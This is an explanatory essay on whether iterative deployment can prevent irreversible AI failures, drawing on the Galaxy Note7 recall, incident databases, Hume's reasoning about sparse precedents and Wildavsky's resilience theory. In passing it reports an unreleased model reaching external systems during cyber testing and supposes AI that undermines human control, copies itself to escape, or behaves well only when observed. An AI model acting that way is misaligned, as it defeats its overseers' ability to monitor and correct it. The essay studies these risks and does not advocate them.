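# Learning from deployment experience when the first serious failure may be irreversible

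## What irreversibility takes away from learning by experience

Learning from deployment experience means making a technology safer by using it, noting what goes wrong and changing the design. Aviation is the usual example. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving artificial intelligence, decades of step-by-step improvement have cut deaths per passenger mile 81-fold since 1970. AI developers now apply the same method to their own systems, and some also describe failures that it could not handle. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles, commits the company to learning from real-world use. It also lists harms that range from a setback for one person to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving", after which nobody could study the failure and do better next time.

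### The cycle and what each step needs

The ordinary cycle has five steps:

1. deploy the system;
2. observe a failure;
3. find its cause;
4. correct the design, the manufacture or the way people use it;
5. deploy again.

Henry Petroski, an engineer at Duke University, wrote about this loop and the role of failure in design. *Fail-Succeed Paradox Plays a Role in Engineers’ Design*, a Los Angeles Times review of his book *To Engineer Is Human*, applies the same loop to bridges, airplanes and toasters.

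Samsung's Galaxy Note7 shows the steps in more detail. Samsung released the phone in August 2016. By 15 September it had 92 US reports of overheating batteries, including 26 of burns, and it recalled about a million phones, according to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) notice *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Due to Serious Fire and Burn Hazards* (2016). Owners could take a refund or a new Note7 with a different battery. Then replacement phones caught fire too. Four weeks after the first notice, CPSC's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* (2016) listed 23 new reports and extended the recall to all 1.9 million phones.

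Samsung's *Our safety promise* says that 700 engineers tested more than 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries. The trade site Appliance Retailer reported that batteries tested on their own failed at about the same rate as whole phones, and that both rates were close to the rate among customers. This suggested that the fault was in the battery cell rather than the rest of the phone. In CFJC Today's *Samsung* (2017), Youkyung Lee of the Associated Press reported that cells from one supplier had damaged upper corners and a pouch with too little room for the electrodes, while cells from the other had bad welds and some lacked protective tape. In September, Samsung had blamed only one supplier. Lee also quoted Park Chul Wan, a former director of a Korean battery research centre, who doubted even the fuller diagnosis and wanted to know what had actually started the fires.

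Each of those steps depended on something the fires had left intact. Customers survived to report them. Nearly all the phones survived too, so engineers had plenty to test. Samsung could absorb a loss that it put at $5.3 billion or more and still pay hundreds of people to look for the cause. And when the first correction failed, the company could try again. People's first explanation of a failure is often incomplete, but the cycle still works because another failure exposes the mistake and they get another attempt.

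Now suppose the first fire had been so destructive that nobody could correct anything (step four) or deploy again (step five). If the damage were bad enough, the evidence and the investigators would be lost too, making step three impossible. That would leave only the design, any tests the makers ran before launch, and their opinion of both.

### The terms

*Iterative deployment* means deliberately releasing a system in steps, observing its use, correcting it, and only then widening access or releasing a stronger one. OpenAI argues that developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. Fortune (2025) reported an objection from Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, that the company's statement leans towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That standard might be tolerable for a phone battery, because the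 evidence arrives while there is still time to act on it. It is much harder to defend when the first incontrovertible evidence would be the disaster itself.

A *recoverable failure* does harm but leaves people able to diagnose it and change the system. After an *irreversible failure*, those affected can no longer restore what they lost or try again. AI developers have already had recoverable failures. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI tightened its sandboxing (the isolation of test systems from outside networks) after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cyber testing. The company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. This followed the ordinary cycle of failure, diagnosis and change, except that it started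 before any release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. An irreversible failure could therefore, in principle, begin inside a laboratory that had not yet deployed anything.

An *incident record* is a collection of reports of harms and near misses involving a kind of system. One is the AI Incident Database, whose examples include an autonomous car that killed a pedestrian and a trading algorithm that set off a market crash. The database has limits as evidence. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell its editors to record publicly documented allegations without ruling on every factual claim. The editors also find their cases in the news, and Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents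 to Insights*, report the criticism that this makes the database less useful for learning how implementations fail. Compilers also disagree about how much must happen before an event is included. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* calls actual harms incidents and potential dangers hazards. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries, lists the level of risk materialization among seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ.

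A *precursor* is an event in the chain leading to a larger accident. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of a safeguard or luck. The two overlap. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004), written for a workshop of specialists from several hazardous industries, describes a near miss as an especially severe precursor because the sequence is only one event short of an accident. A worn sensor in a factory robot may be only a precursor. A near miss occurs if the robot then swings its arm through the spot where a worker stood a moment earlier.

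Atherton and McGregor use a narrower definition. Their editors count a near harm when a nearby worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, but usually not when the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. The rule keeps out trivial events. It also leaves the collection with few records of such safeguards working, although an engineer would want to know how often they were needed.

### Irreversible for whom

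Irreversibility has degrees, and one way to measure them is by who can still complete the cycle of learning from a failure and making changes. The pedestrian's death was irreversible for the pedestrian, but carmakers, regulators and other road users remained and could change the cars. Engineers learned much of what they know about safety this way, including in aviation, and the people who benefited from the lessons were mostly not the people who were harmed.

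A failure can also destroy the organisation responsible for it. A smaller firm might not have survived the Note7. Its competitors could still have studied the failure, but how well is uncertain. Kaye (2017), the Commission's chairman, admitted in *Statement from Chairman Elliot F. Kaye* that Samsung had put more people on this one problem than his entire agency employed, and that the agency could not match the company's investigation. If Samsung had collapsed in October 2016, much of the ability to find the cause might have been lost.

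The same reasoning applies to a whole society. If its institutions or food supply fail beyond repair, other societies may learn from the failure, provided they are outside the damage and can find out what happened, but no society is outside the damage when the loss falls on everyone.

A failure that harms everyone could still leave people alive. The possible failures OpenAI describes include an AI that undermines human control and an authoritarian regime that gains a lasting lead from advanced AI. If either became permanent, billions of people might see what had gone wrong, and might even work out why, but be unable to correct it. Extinction would leave nobody to observe or diagnose the failure, but in both cases humanity would have no second chance to get it right.

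### Why a record may contain no catastrophe

The claim that a serious failure has never happened can be true because the system is new, because a long record happens to contain no such failure, or because nobody would have survived to record one. People often confuse these explanations, which call for different responses.

When the Note7 went on sale, there was no record of it in use. An empty record is not evidence of either safety or danger. Using the product fills the record but also carries risk. With young technologies, it can be hard even to decide what to record. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) warns that it may be impossible to define a reportable precursor precisely for them. Each new AI model also starts, at least in part, without a record of use. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models and different training methods useful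 but not definitive for later models.

A long record without failure can hide a serious flaw. In a lecture reported in Northwestern Engineering's *Success and Failure in Engineering* (2012), Petroski asked his audience to imagine the Titanic missing its iceberg. Each later crossing would have seemed to confirm that the ship was unsinkable, even though its bulkheads were still faulty. Rival builders would have copied them into larger, faster ships with fewer lifeboats, until one of those ships hit ice. Petroski told Faith & Leadership much the same about the Fukushima nuclear plant, which ran for years before an earthquake and tsunami overwhelmed it. He said that while something is a success, "it doesn't teach much".

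A thousand safe crossings do give a shipowner some evidence about the odds on the next one, and statisticians can calculate how much. But that evidence applies to ships and seas like those in the record, and success tends to lead people to change the ships. Petroski's other example was the suspension bridge. John Roebling gave his Niagara bridge of the 1850s weight, stiffness, stays and trusses. Later engineers pared these away to save money, so their bridges were lighter and more flexible than the ones that had earned the good record. In 1940 the Tacoma Narrows bridge twisted itself apart.

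A failure that would end humanity raises a separate difficulty, because nobody would be left to record it. Anyone who checks the record will find that no such failure has happened, whether the yearly chance of it was one in a million or one in fifty. People therefore cannot treat their own survival as evidence of safety in quite the way a shipowner can treat a run of safe crossings, because shipping records would have shown any sinkings. This difficulty does not extend to near misses, which people would survive and could record.

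AI can be in all of these situations at once. A newly released model has no record. Chatbots as a family have been used for years without a catastrophe on the scale at issue. And if the feared failure is human extinction, no incident database will ever contain a case. Someone who says "there is no data" and someone who answers "there are years of safe use" may both be right, if the first means the new model or extinction and the second means chatbots as a family.

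### What people can still learn beforehand

Even if nobody can learn from an irreversible failure after it happens, people may still be able to learn something about it in advance.

Smaller failures are one source of experience. The National Academy of Engineering's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004) describes a learning cycle in which investigators find and correct the root cause of a lesser event, or precursor, and so prevent the accident. The Academy's committee thought near misses especially valuable to organisations that had never had a major accident, since they show parts of what one would be like. It also held that precursors are often easier to analyse than accidents, because an accident can destroy the evidence. It noted that near misses had preceded the Concorde crash, the Paddington train crash in London and an explosion at a Morton Salt chemical plant, and that some of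 the same events recurred in the disasters. But all three examples start from a catastrophe, so they do not show how many similar near misses were followed by no accident. The committee itself warned that hindsight makes accidents seem more predictable than they were.

Developers can also learn from tests. Samsung's engineers reproduced the battery fires in the laboratory at roughly the rate seen in the field. OpenAI proposes testing riskier models in secure settings, then perhaps releasing them only into constrained environments or to trusted users.

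Theory and calculation can catch mistakes before there is anything to test. In Petroski's example, an engineer is designing a bridge for loads of 50,000 pounds when a colleague asks whether some of the trucks might be heavier. For complex plants, analysts use *probabilistic risk analysis*, which breaks a system into parts, identifies the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimates how likely each one is. These estimates depend on assumptions, such as that two safeguards fail independently of each other. Precursors can reveal that this assumption is wrong without an accident, if the two safeguards keep failing together more often than the model predicts.

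All this is evidence about parts of the accident, or about smaller accidents like it. People have to infer how the parts would combine, and when the failure is irreversible, nobody can check that inference against the event. Samsung's first diagnosis of its phone fires, for example, looked sound until the replacement phones also caught fire.

The four main positions disagree about how far such an inference can be trusted. Supporters of learning by limited deployment think that small steps will reveal most problems while they are still recoverable. Others expect that experience will no longer be enough at the first critical try, the first occasion on which a system could cause an irreversible failure, so safety depends on the system not causing one. A third group would try to establish safety beforehand, through testing and a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli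 and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A fourth group would wait, arguing that people can make up for a delay but not for an irreversible mistake. The disagreement is largely about what a record without serious failures shows, whether minor incidents give warning of an irreversible one, and whether organisations learn from their incidents.

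## Hume on reasoning from few or no precedents

Anyone who predicts an irreversible failure, or predicts that there will be none, is reasoning from few precedents or none. The Scottish philosopher David Hume explained how people make predictions from experience, including when they have little of it, in *Of the probability of causes*, a chapter of his eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*. He thought that confidence in a prediction depends on how regularly one kind of event has followed another and how closely the new case resembles the old ones. Advanced AI raises difficulties on both counts, because no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale at issue, and the system that might do so could differ from all earlier ones.

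### How experience adds up

In his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, Hume argued that nobody can discover what causes what by reasoning alone. People know only from experience, for example, that a falling pebble won't put out the sun. In a passage that Luminarium reprints, he imagined a very able reasoner who carefully examined an entirely new object but could not tell what had produced it or what it would do. If Hume was right, nobody could establish that a completely new kind of machine was safe just by inspecting it. But most new machines have some familiar parts, so engineers can learn something by inspecting them.

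According to Hume, people learn about causes through repetition. The first time one event follows another adds little or nothing to belief, the second time adds something, and belief grows slowly towards full assurance. Adults can draw a conclusion from a single experiment if they have prepared and examined it properly, because they have already learned that similar causes tend to have similar effects. Accident investigators rely on this kind of reasoning whenever they learn from one crash. Hume illustrated the search for a hidden cause with a stopped clock. A peasant can say only that it often goes wrong, while a craftsman may find a grain of dust in the works.

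Past cases often have mixed outcomes. Hume supposed that out of every twenty ships that go to sea, nineteen return. Someone who sees twenty more leave port will expect nineteen to return, and will expect any particular ship to return, but with some doubt. Each past voyage has equal weight, and the balance between good and bad outcomes determines the strength of the belief. In *Of Miracles*, a section of the *Enquiry*, Hume wrote that a hundred cases against fifty leave a doubtful expectation, whereas a hundred against one give fairly strong assurance.

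When all twenty ships have come back, the counting method gives no figure for the chance of a loss, because there are no losses to set against the successes. Hume thought that a short unbroken record deserves less confidence than a long one, but he had no formula for how much less. Richard Price, who edited Thomas Bayes's work on probability, later offered a mathematical answer.

Only real observations add up in this way. Hume wrote that a person who deliberately repeats an idea in his mind, with one past experience behind it, will be no more inclined to believe it than if he had considered it once. Going over a story of AI catastrophe for years adds no new observations, and neither does telling the story of one safe launch a hundred times. Hume did allow that long, unintentional repetition can produce belief through custom and education, so people may come to feel sure of something they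 have only heard often.

### When the new case differs from the old ones

Even a large number of observations is of limited use for drawing conclusions about a different kind of thing. In Hume's *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*, the sceptical character Philo illustrates this with the circulation of the blood. People who have observed circulation in human beings can be confident that it happens in the next human being. Observing it in frogs and fishes gives a strong presumption that it happens in humans too. Inferring from animals that sap circulates in plants is much weaker, and Philo says that those who hastily drew this conclusion turned out to be mistaken. The observations may be equally sound in each case, but they become less relevant as the new case differs more from what was observed.

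Philo also said that a change in size, situation, arrangement, age, or the surrounding air and objects should make a careful person hesitate. Any of these changes might have unexpected consequences, and new experiments are needed to find out whether they matter. Roebling's successors changed the weight and stiffness of his suspension bridge design and still relied on its good record. AI developers make similar changes when they train larger models and connect them to tools and other computers. The earlier models' record is still some evidence about the new ones, since any remaining resemblance leaves some foundation for probability, as Hume wrote in the *Treatise*. But that evidence gets weaker with each change, and Hume gave no way to measure how much weaker.

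### The prince who had never seen frost

In *Of Miracles*, Hume told of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of the effects of frost. The prince had always lived in a warm climate and had only ever seen liquid water. Hume thought that he "reasoned justly" and was right to ask for very strong testimony, because the reports described a state of nature unlike anything he knew.

The reports were true. In a note, Hume explained why even a good reasoner would not have expected water to freeze. Water stays completely liquid until it reaches the freezing point and then turns solid, rather than hardening gradually as the weather cools. Suppose the prince had measured the water in his palace pond ten thousand times, at temperatures between 20 and 35 degrees Celsius. He would have learned that cooling makes water colder and leaves it liquid. Another ten thousand measurements in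 that range would have made the rule seem better supported, but he would still have had no evidence about what happens at zero.

Hume praises the prince for doubting the travellers, but the prince did not know enough to be sure that they were wrong. In the same note, Hume says that the people of Sumatra have always seen water fluid in their own climate but have never seen it in Muscovy in winter, so they "cannot reasonably be positive" about what would happen there.

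His mistake also did him no harm. If he had been about to send his fleet up a northern river for the winter, it would have been sensible to take the possibility of ice seriously before he believed in it. He could have questioned more travellers, or sent one ship ahead. There are no such travellers to question about an irreversible failure that harms everyone, because nobody has been through one and come back.

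### Effects with no parallel

The prince lacked experience that other people had, but in a later section of the *Enquiry*, Hume considered a case where nobody has relevant experience. He did not see how anyone could form any conjecture about the cause of an effect that was "entirely singular" and did not belong to any known species.

He illustrated the difference with a footprint. Someone who finds the print of one human foot on a beach can infer that the sea has washed away a second, because people already know a great deal about human beings, including that they usually have two feet. If the print were all anyone knew about the creature, it would show only that something of that shape had pressed into the sand. Hume made a similar point about a pair of scales. If a ten-ounce weight on one side rises, the other side must hold more than ten ounces, but this gives no reason to think that it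 holds either more or less than a hundred. Similarly, a test that an AI model passes shows a minimum level of ability, and people need other evidence to judge where the ability stops.

In the *Dialogues*, Hume applied this to the origin of the universe. The character Cleanthes argues that the world resembles a machine and so probably had a designer. Philo replies that people have seen ships and cities being built, but they have no experience of the origin of worlds, which they would need to draw this conclusion. He doubts that the behaviour of a part is a good guide to the whole, and asks whether anyone could learn how a human being is generated by watching a hair grow. The same doubt applies to probabilistic risk analysis, which estimates the chance of an unprecedented accident from what analysts know about a plant's parts.

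Cleanthes has a good answer, which is that by Philo's standard people could not accept that the Earth moves, since nobody has seen other earths moving. Philo replies that people have seen other earths moving, since the Moon and Venus turn and other planets have moons that go round them. So a thing can be one of a kind and still belong to a wider group that people have observed. Human extinction caused by AI would be a first, but there have been earlier AI systems, failed safeguards and extinctions of other species. It is debatable whether any of these resembles human extinction caused by AI as closely as Venus resembles the Earth.

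### A world "too young" for some conclusions

There are few societies to learn from, and they change while people study them. In *Of Civil Liberty*, Hume suspected that the world was "still too young to fix many general truths in politics". He wrote that people had less than three thousand years of experience to draw on, and that nobody knew what to expect from a great change in people's education, customs or principles.

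Hume's example of a conclusion drawn too early came from the ancient critic Longinus, who relied on two cases. Learning flourished in Greece and then in Rome while they were free, and declined in each after they lost their liberty. Longinus concluded that the arts and sciences could flourish only under a free government. His inference had some basis, because each case showed both the rise and the fall. But the arts later flourished in papal Rome, in Florence as the Medici took power, and in France, which had scarcely ever been free. Hume also disputed Machiavelli's warning that a weak prince who relied on a single minister would lose his throne to that minister. He observed that ministers had governed for almost all the princes of Europe for nearly two centuries without this happening.

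Hume made several predictions in the essay, although it could be read as advice to make none. People who cite him against warnings about new dangers seldom mention that he gave one at the end, about governments borrowing against future taxes, a practice he called modern. He thought this borrowing might in time make taxes intolerable and that the danger was close for all free governments, especially his own, and he urged Britain to be more frugal with public money. He had little history to rely on beyond the case of the Dutch, who in his view had nearly ruined themselves, but he had an account of how the harm would come about. He thought this was enough to justify some caution, though not certainty.

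### How this differs from the problem of induction

Hume is better known for a more general doubt, now called the problem of induction. People assume that things which have gone together in the past will go together in the future. Hume found no argument that proves this, and he concluded that people believe it out of custom or instinct.

This doubt applies equally to every prediction, so it cannot be a reason to trust one forecast and distrust another. Anyone who used it against forecasts of AI catastrophe would also have to give up expecting a dropped stone to fall. Hume thought it had no lasting effect on conduct, because people have to act and cannot help reasoning from experience when they do.

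The argument from few precedents assumes that people can learn from the past, and concerns how much relevant experience they have. People have seen countless stones fall, all much alike, but have never seen a world begin. This difference in evidence between the two predictions would remain even if someone solved the general problem of induction.

### Hume against predictions of AI catastrophe

Some critics of AI forecasts use Hume in this second way. They argue that the claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI system would destroy humanity is about cause and effect, so nobody can prove it like a mathematical theorem. People would have to learn it from experience, and they have no experience of such systems. Long chains of plausible reasoning do not make up for this, since each step may contain a mistake that only observation would expose. The critics add that history is full of complicated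 changes that nobody foresaw, and give the example that a blacksmith in 1450 could not have predicted the semiconductor.

They want forecasters to be less certain and to give more weight to studies of how real systems behave, but they do not conclude that AI is harmless. The AI developer Anthropic gives related reasons for preferring experiment to theory.

This is a good argument against being nearly certain of disaster. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% claims to know a great deal about machines that do not exist yet, including how they will pursue their goals and how people will respond. People usually learn such things by observation.

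But the same reasoning applies to a person who puts the chance at one in ten thousand. The claim that a superintelligent system would remain under human control is also a claim about cause and effect, and nobody has experience of such a system. Good behaviour by present models becomes weaker evidence about later models as they come to differ. A developer who reasons from today's chatbots to much stronger systems is in the position of Hume's prince, who had seen water many times but only in a warm climate.

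Some of the critics go further and use Hume to predict that catastrophe is unlikely. They argue that if all knowledge comes from observation, even a superintelligent system would have to wait for experiments, which would slow it down. They may well be right, but they are using a general theory of knowledge to predict how an unprecedented system would behave. They cannot hold that prediction with much confidence while rejecting their opponents' predictions for being too theoretical.

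The critics also face a practical difficulty, because Hume's remedy for too little experience is more experience. One supporter of the argument has therefore concluded that developers need to build stronger AI, perhaps under strict regulation, to learn how dangerous it is. For an irreversible failure, this can work only if earlier, safer experiments are similar enough to be informative.

### What more uncertainty does to an estimate

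Another reply to the critics is that forecasters should indeed be less certain, but that this uncertainty can be inconsistent with a tiny estimate of the risk. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe below 0.5% but also admits a 10% chance that future evidence will justify an estimate of 5% or more. These opinions are inconsistent because a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. The 10% chance of an estimate of 5% or more contributes at least 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%, and the other possibilities can only add to it.

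The arithmetic is sound, and it also limits high estimates. Someone who admits a 20% chance of later having good reason to say 50% cannot consistently hold 95% today. Even if they would be certain of disaster in every other case, the average would be 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 1, or 90%. So people with very high or very low estimates have to moderate them if they admit that they might learn something important. How much depends on how likely they think this is, and Hume's argument includes no estimate of that.

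How people combine the estimates they find credible also matters. A forecaster who used to put the risk at 0.1%, and now thinks 10% is equally likely to be right, should act on the average, about 5%. Becoming less certain has made the estimate fifty times larger. A strict follower of Hume might answer that no probability is justified here. That position is consistent, but someone who holds it cannot call the risk low, and someone still has to decide whether to release the system.

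Critics call the mistake of ignoring this the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to reason that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. For example, a walker who has never heard of anyone being poisoned by an unfamiliar mushroom would be wrong to conclude that it is safe to eat. Anyone who goes from "there is no evidence of catastrophe" to "it is safe to proceed" commits the fallacy, but those who use Hume only to argue for humility and better evidence do not.

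The mushroom example can mislead in the other direction, however. The walker is cautious because some mushrooms are known to be poisonous. Hardly anyone would hesitate over an unfamiliar brand of bread. People lack experience with the particular item in both cases, but they compare it with different groups of things.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

Statisticians call such a group a *reference class*, meaning the past cases that someone treats as similar enough to a new one to support a prediction about it. Hume gave an example without using the term. He estimated that Europe had had about two thousand absolute rulers in the previous two centuries, and judged that none was as bad as Tiberius, Caligula, Nero or Domitian, who were four of the first twelve Roman emperors. Someone predicting whether the next absolute ruler would be that bad could start from none in two thousand or from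 four in twelve. Both counts might be accurate, and counting more rulers of either kind would not settle which to use. The choice depends on whether the new ruler is more like the recent European rulers or the early Roman emperors.

The same thing happens with AI. People who think the danger is overstated point out that human societies have controlled coerced populations for millennia, so they should be able to control AI systems. Their opponents reply that AI is different, because enslaved people had ordinary human goals and limited power, whereas a superintelligent system might be far more capable than its controllers and have goals that no human has. The sceptics may also say that humans and chimpanzees do not pursue single goals relentlessly, so there is little reason to expect a machine to do so. Their opponents again reply that AI is different, because a clever enough system would find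 unforeseen ways of pursuing its goals.

The sceptics object that this answer is always available, because somebody can always imagine a future system strong enough to make any historical comparison irrelevant. No present observation could then count against the prediction. They also think such arguments have a poor record. The factions that debated Russia's future before the revolution argued passionately about the nature of the working class and largely overlooked things that economists now consider more important, such as how knowledge is dispersed among many people. Historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with access to the archives. If the past is so hard to explain, the sceptics say, people should not trust a theory about machines that nobody has built.

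This is partly right. Saying that AI is different weakens a comparison without supplying a better one. If the history of coerced populations is a poor guide, there is less reason to expect control but no new reason to expect disaster, so those who predict disaster need separate evidence for it. But a sceptic can protect a favourite comparison in much the same way, by describing AI so broadly, as "a new technology" for instance, that the description leaves out its unusual features. The claim that theoretical predictions usually fail also depends on a reference class, in this case a class of arguments, which somebody has to choose and count.

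The right class of precedents often depends on the question. Electricity, television and the internet are reasonable guides to how fast businesses will adopt AI, because adoption depends on costs, habits and equipment in every case. But none of them did much mental work, so their failure to replace human mental work is weak evidence about whether a technology designed to do all of it could succeed. Philo's planets were good evidence about the Earth because they resembled it in the respect that mattered, their motion.

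People on both sides could make more progress by saying which difference they have in mind and what they expect it to cause. If the worry is that an AI system could copy itself to other computers and escape control, researchers can check whether present models can do this and whether existing safeguards stop them. The results would support some comparisons and weaken others. The travellers who told Hume's Indian prince about frost said where and when it occurs. If someone says only that a much stronger system would be different in some way, there is nothing yet to check, and the sceptics are right to be unimpressed.

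## The case for learning by limited deployment

Supporters of limited deployment want to gather the experience that Hume thought predictions need, but on a small scale, where failures do little harm. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky turned this into a general theory, arguing that people become safer mostly by taking risks, finding out what goes wrong and getting better at recovering from it. OpenAI and others now make similar arguments about AI.

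### Trial and error as a source of safety

Wildavsky compared anticipation, which means predicting a danger and preventing it, with resilience, which means being able to deal with a danger once it has appeared and learn from it. In an encyclopedia entry for Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky explained that anticipation works only if people know what the harm will be, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. People often don't know these things about a new technology. Resilience requires less foresight, but it requires wealth, knowledge and capable organisations that people can apply to problems they didn't expect.

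One argument for trials is that they reveal dangers nobody thought to look for. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Wildavsky (1979) pointed out that the evils that might occur are endless compared with those that have, so anyone who tried to rule them all out beforehand would never finish. He also noted that first models are rarely reliable, and that a second generation can't learn from the first if nobody builds the first. He thought the steam engine would never have survived a rule that required a guarantee against error before any trial.

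His other argument was that forbidding trials also reduces safety. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book, gives several examples. If a government bans one artificial sweetener, people consume more of another. If it blocks nuclear power, people burn more coal and wood. If needless precautions make flying expensive, more people drive. The people harmed by the substitute are hard to identify, so regulators seldom get the blame.

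In the 1979 letter, Wildavsky asked for a balance between precaution and trial and error, with people guarding in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils and coping with the rest as they came. He also said he would want to limit nuclear power if it ever threatened to dominate the energy industry, because a country with several sources of energy can survive the failure of one.

According to Short's (1990) review essay *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky preferred anticipation when people can predict a change well and know what to do about it. This condition depends on what people know and leaves out whether anyone can undo the harm. People know little about how an AI catastrophe would happen, so by this test they should rely on resilience, but resilience works only if somebody is left with the means to recover.

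Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice" has the same gap. The rule is that a whole system stays stable because its parts take risks, and some of them fail. A phone company can go bankrupt while its rivals learn to make better batteries. When a single trial puts everyone at risk, there is no smaller part to sacrifice. Wildavsky wrote in his letter, "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left." He was complaining about people who refuse all risk, but his sentence also fairly describes the problem with irreversible failures.

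Short also doubted some of the evidence. Wildavsky had reasoned that because society keeps getting safer even as new hazards arrive, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replied that many "new" hazards were old ones that scientists had only just discovered. He also gave governments some of the credit for better health, because they had actively monitored it. Such monitoring is a form of anticipation, so a general improvement in safety can't show which strategy produced it.

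### OpenAI's argument from gradual progress

OpenAI set out its own version in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which used AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI systems generally smarter than humans. The company noted that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it hard to plan without experience. It would therefore release less powerful systems first, to "minimize 'one shot to get it right' scenarios", so irreversible failure was part of the argument from the beginning. OpenAI hoped that living with weaker systems would help people adapt their laws, economies and safety methods before a strong one arrived. It also promised to change its plans significantly if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted, but it didn't say what evidence would show such a shift.

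In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it once imagined AGI as a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to one that changes the world. If that were right, existing systems would be useful mainly for practice, and developers should treat them with much more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, so it thinks developers can learn from each one how to make the next safe.

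But progress can be gradual in one respect and abrupt in another. Water can cool by a degree a day and still freeze suddenly. An AI model might get slightly better at breaking into computers every month until it could get past a defence that had stopped every earlier model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar objection in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He agrees with releasing models step by step for now, but expects some safety methods to stop working between one model and the next, perhaps just as the models become capable enough for this to be dangerous.

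Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thinks learning by limited deployment works best when a company deploys very often and changes little each time. He wasn't convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little from one another (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

### Anthropic's argument for experiments

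Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes a related argument, though more for studying strong models than for releasing them. Anthropic held that researchers make little progress on something they can't examine closely, and that there are too many possible AI systems and failures to explore "from the armchair alone". It thought small models would not be enough, because some of the worst problems might appear only in systems able to deceive people or form strategies that people don't understand. It expected most of the evidence to come from training and testing models. Anthropic had trained an early version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing Claude to the public.

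Anthropic also described how such experiments could mislead. In its optimistic scenario, existing safety methods are already nearly good enough, and in its pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people. The pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist.

Good behaviour by today's models would then be only weak evidence for the optimistic scenario. Suppose, for illustration, that they would behave well with a probability of 95% in the optimistic scenario and 90% in the pessimistic one. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and then saw the models behave well, should raise the probability of the optimistic scenario from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. Repeating the test would help only if the results were independent, and the results of ten tests of the same model probably aren't. Bad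 behaviour would be more informative, since it would be twice as likely in the pessimistic scenario. Anthropic concluded that developers should assume they may be in the pessimistic scenario until they have sufficient evidence that they aren't.

### Resilience outside the laboratory

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, focus more on what the rest of society can do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks and argue that drastic measures based on the fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse. They are confident partly because they expect change to be gradual. Narayanan's slides of the same title put the transformative effects of AI "over decades", which would leave a good deal of time to adapt.

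The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* uses computer security as its main historical example. The internet made new attacks possible, including worms that spread from one computer to another and did billions of dollars of damage. People responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and getting better at distributing repairs, rather than by restricting access to computers. Automatic tools have long searched for flaws on a scale that no human could match. Attackers and defenders could both download these tools freely, but defenders had better access to their own systems and made good use of the tools.

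Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this was painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. They also distinguish the slow spread of AI through the economy from its misuse, because an attacker needn't wait for businesses to reorganise. They argue against relying on restrictions because, they say, models anyone can download are at most months behind the best ones. If restrictions gain only a few months, they think governments should use that time to strengthen the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids.

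This is a strong argument about recoverable attacks. The worms left behind working computers and people who could repair the rest, so defenders had many chances to improve. It is less clear that the example applies to an engineered disease. For that threat, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These are sensible, but they have to work before an attack succeeds, so they are closer to what Wildavsky called anticipation. People could test the screening by placing suspicious orders themselves, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend tests of this kind. But people couldn't safely learn how good the screening was by waiting for an epidemic.

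### What has to be true for it to work

These authors don't all expect the same future. But if limited deployment is to prevent an irreversible failure, five things have to be true:

1. Progress is gradual, so each system is fairly similar to the one before.
2. People can see the failures when they happen.
3. The early failures are recoverable.
4. The lessons carry over to stronger systems.
5. People have time to apply the lessons before stronger systems arrive.

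Some of these could be true without the others. Gradual progress won't help much if a model behaves well whenever people are watching. An obvious failure won't help much either if competitors have already released something stronger. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks catastrophe is most likely in the cases where the cycle of trial and correction fails.

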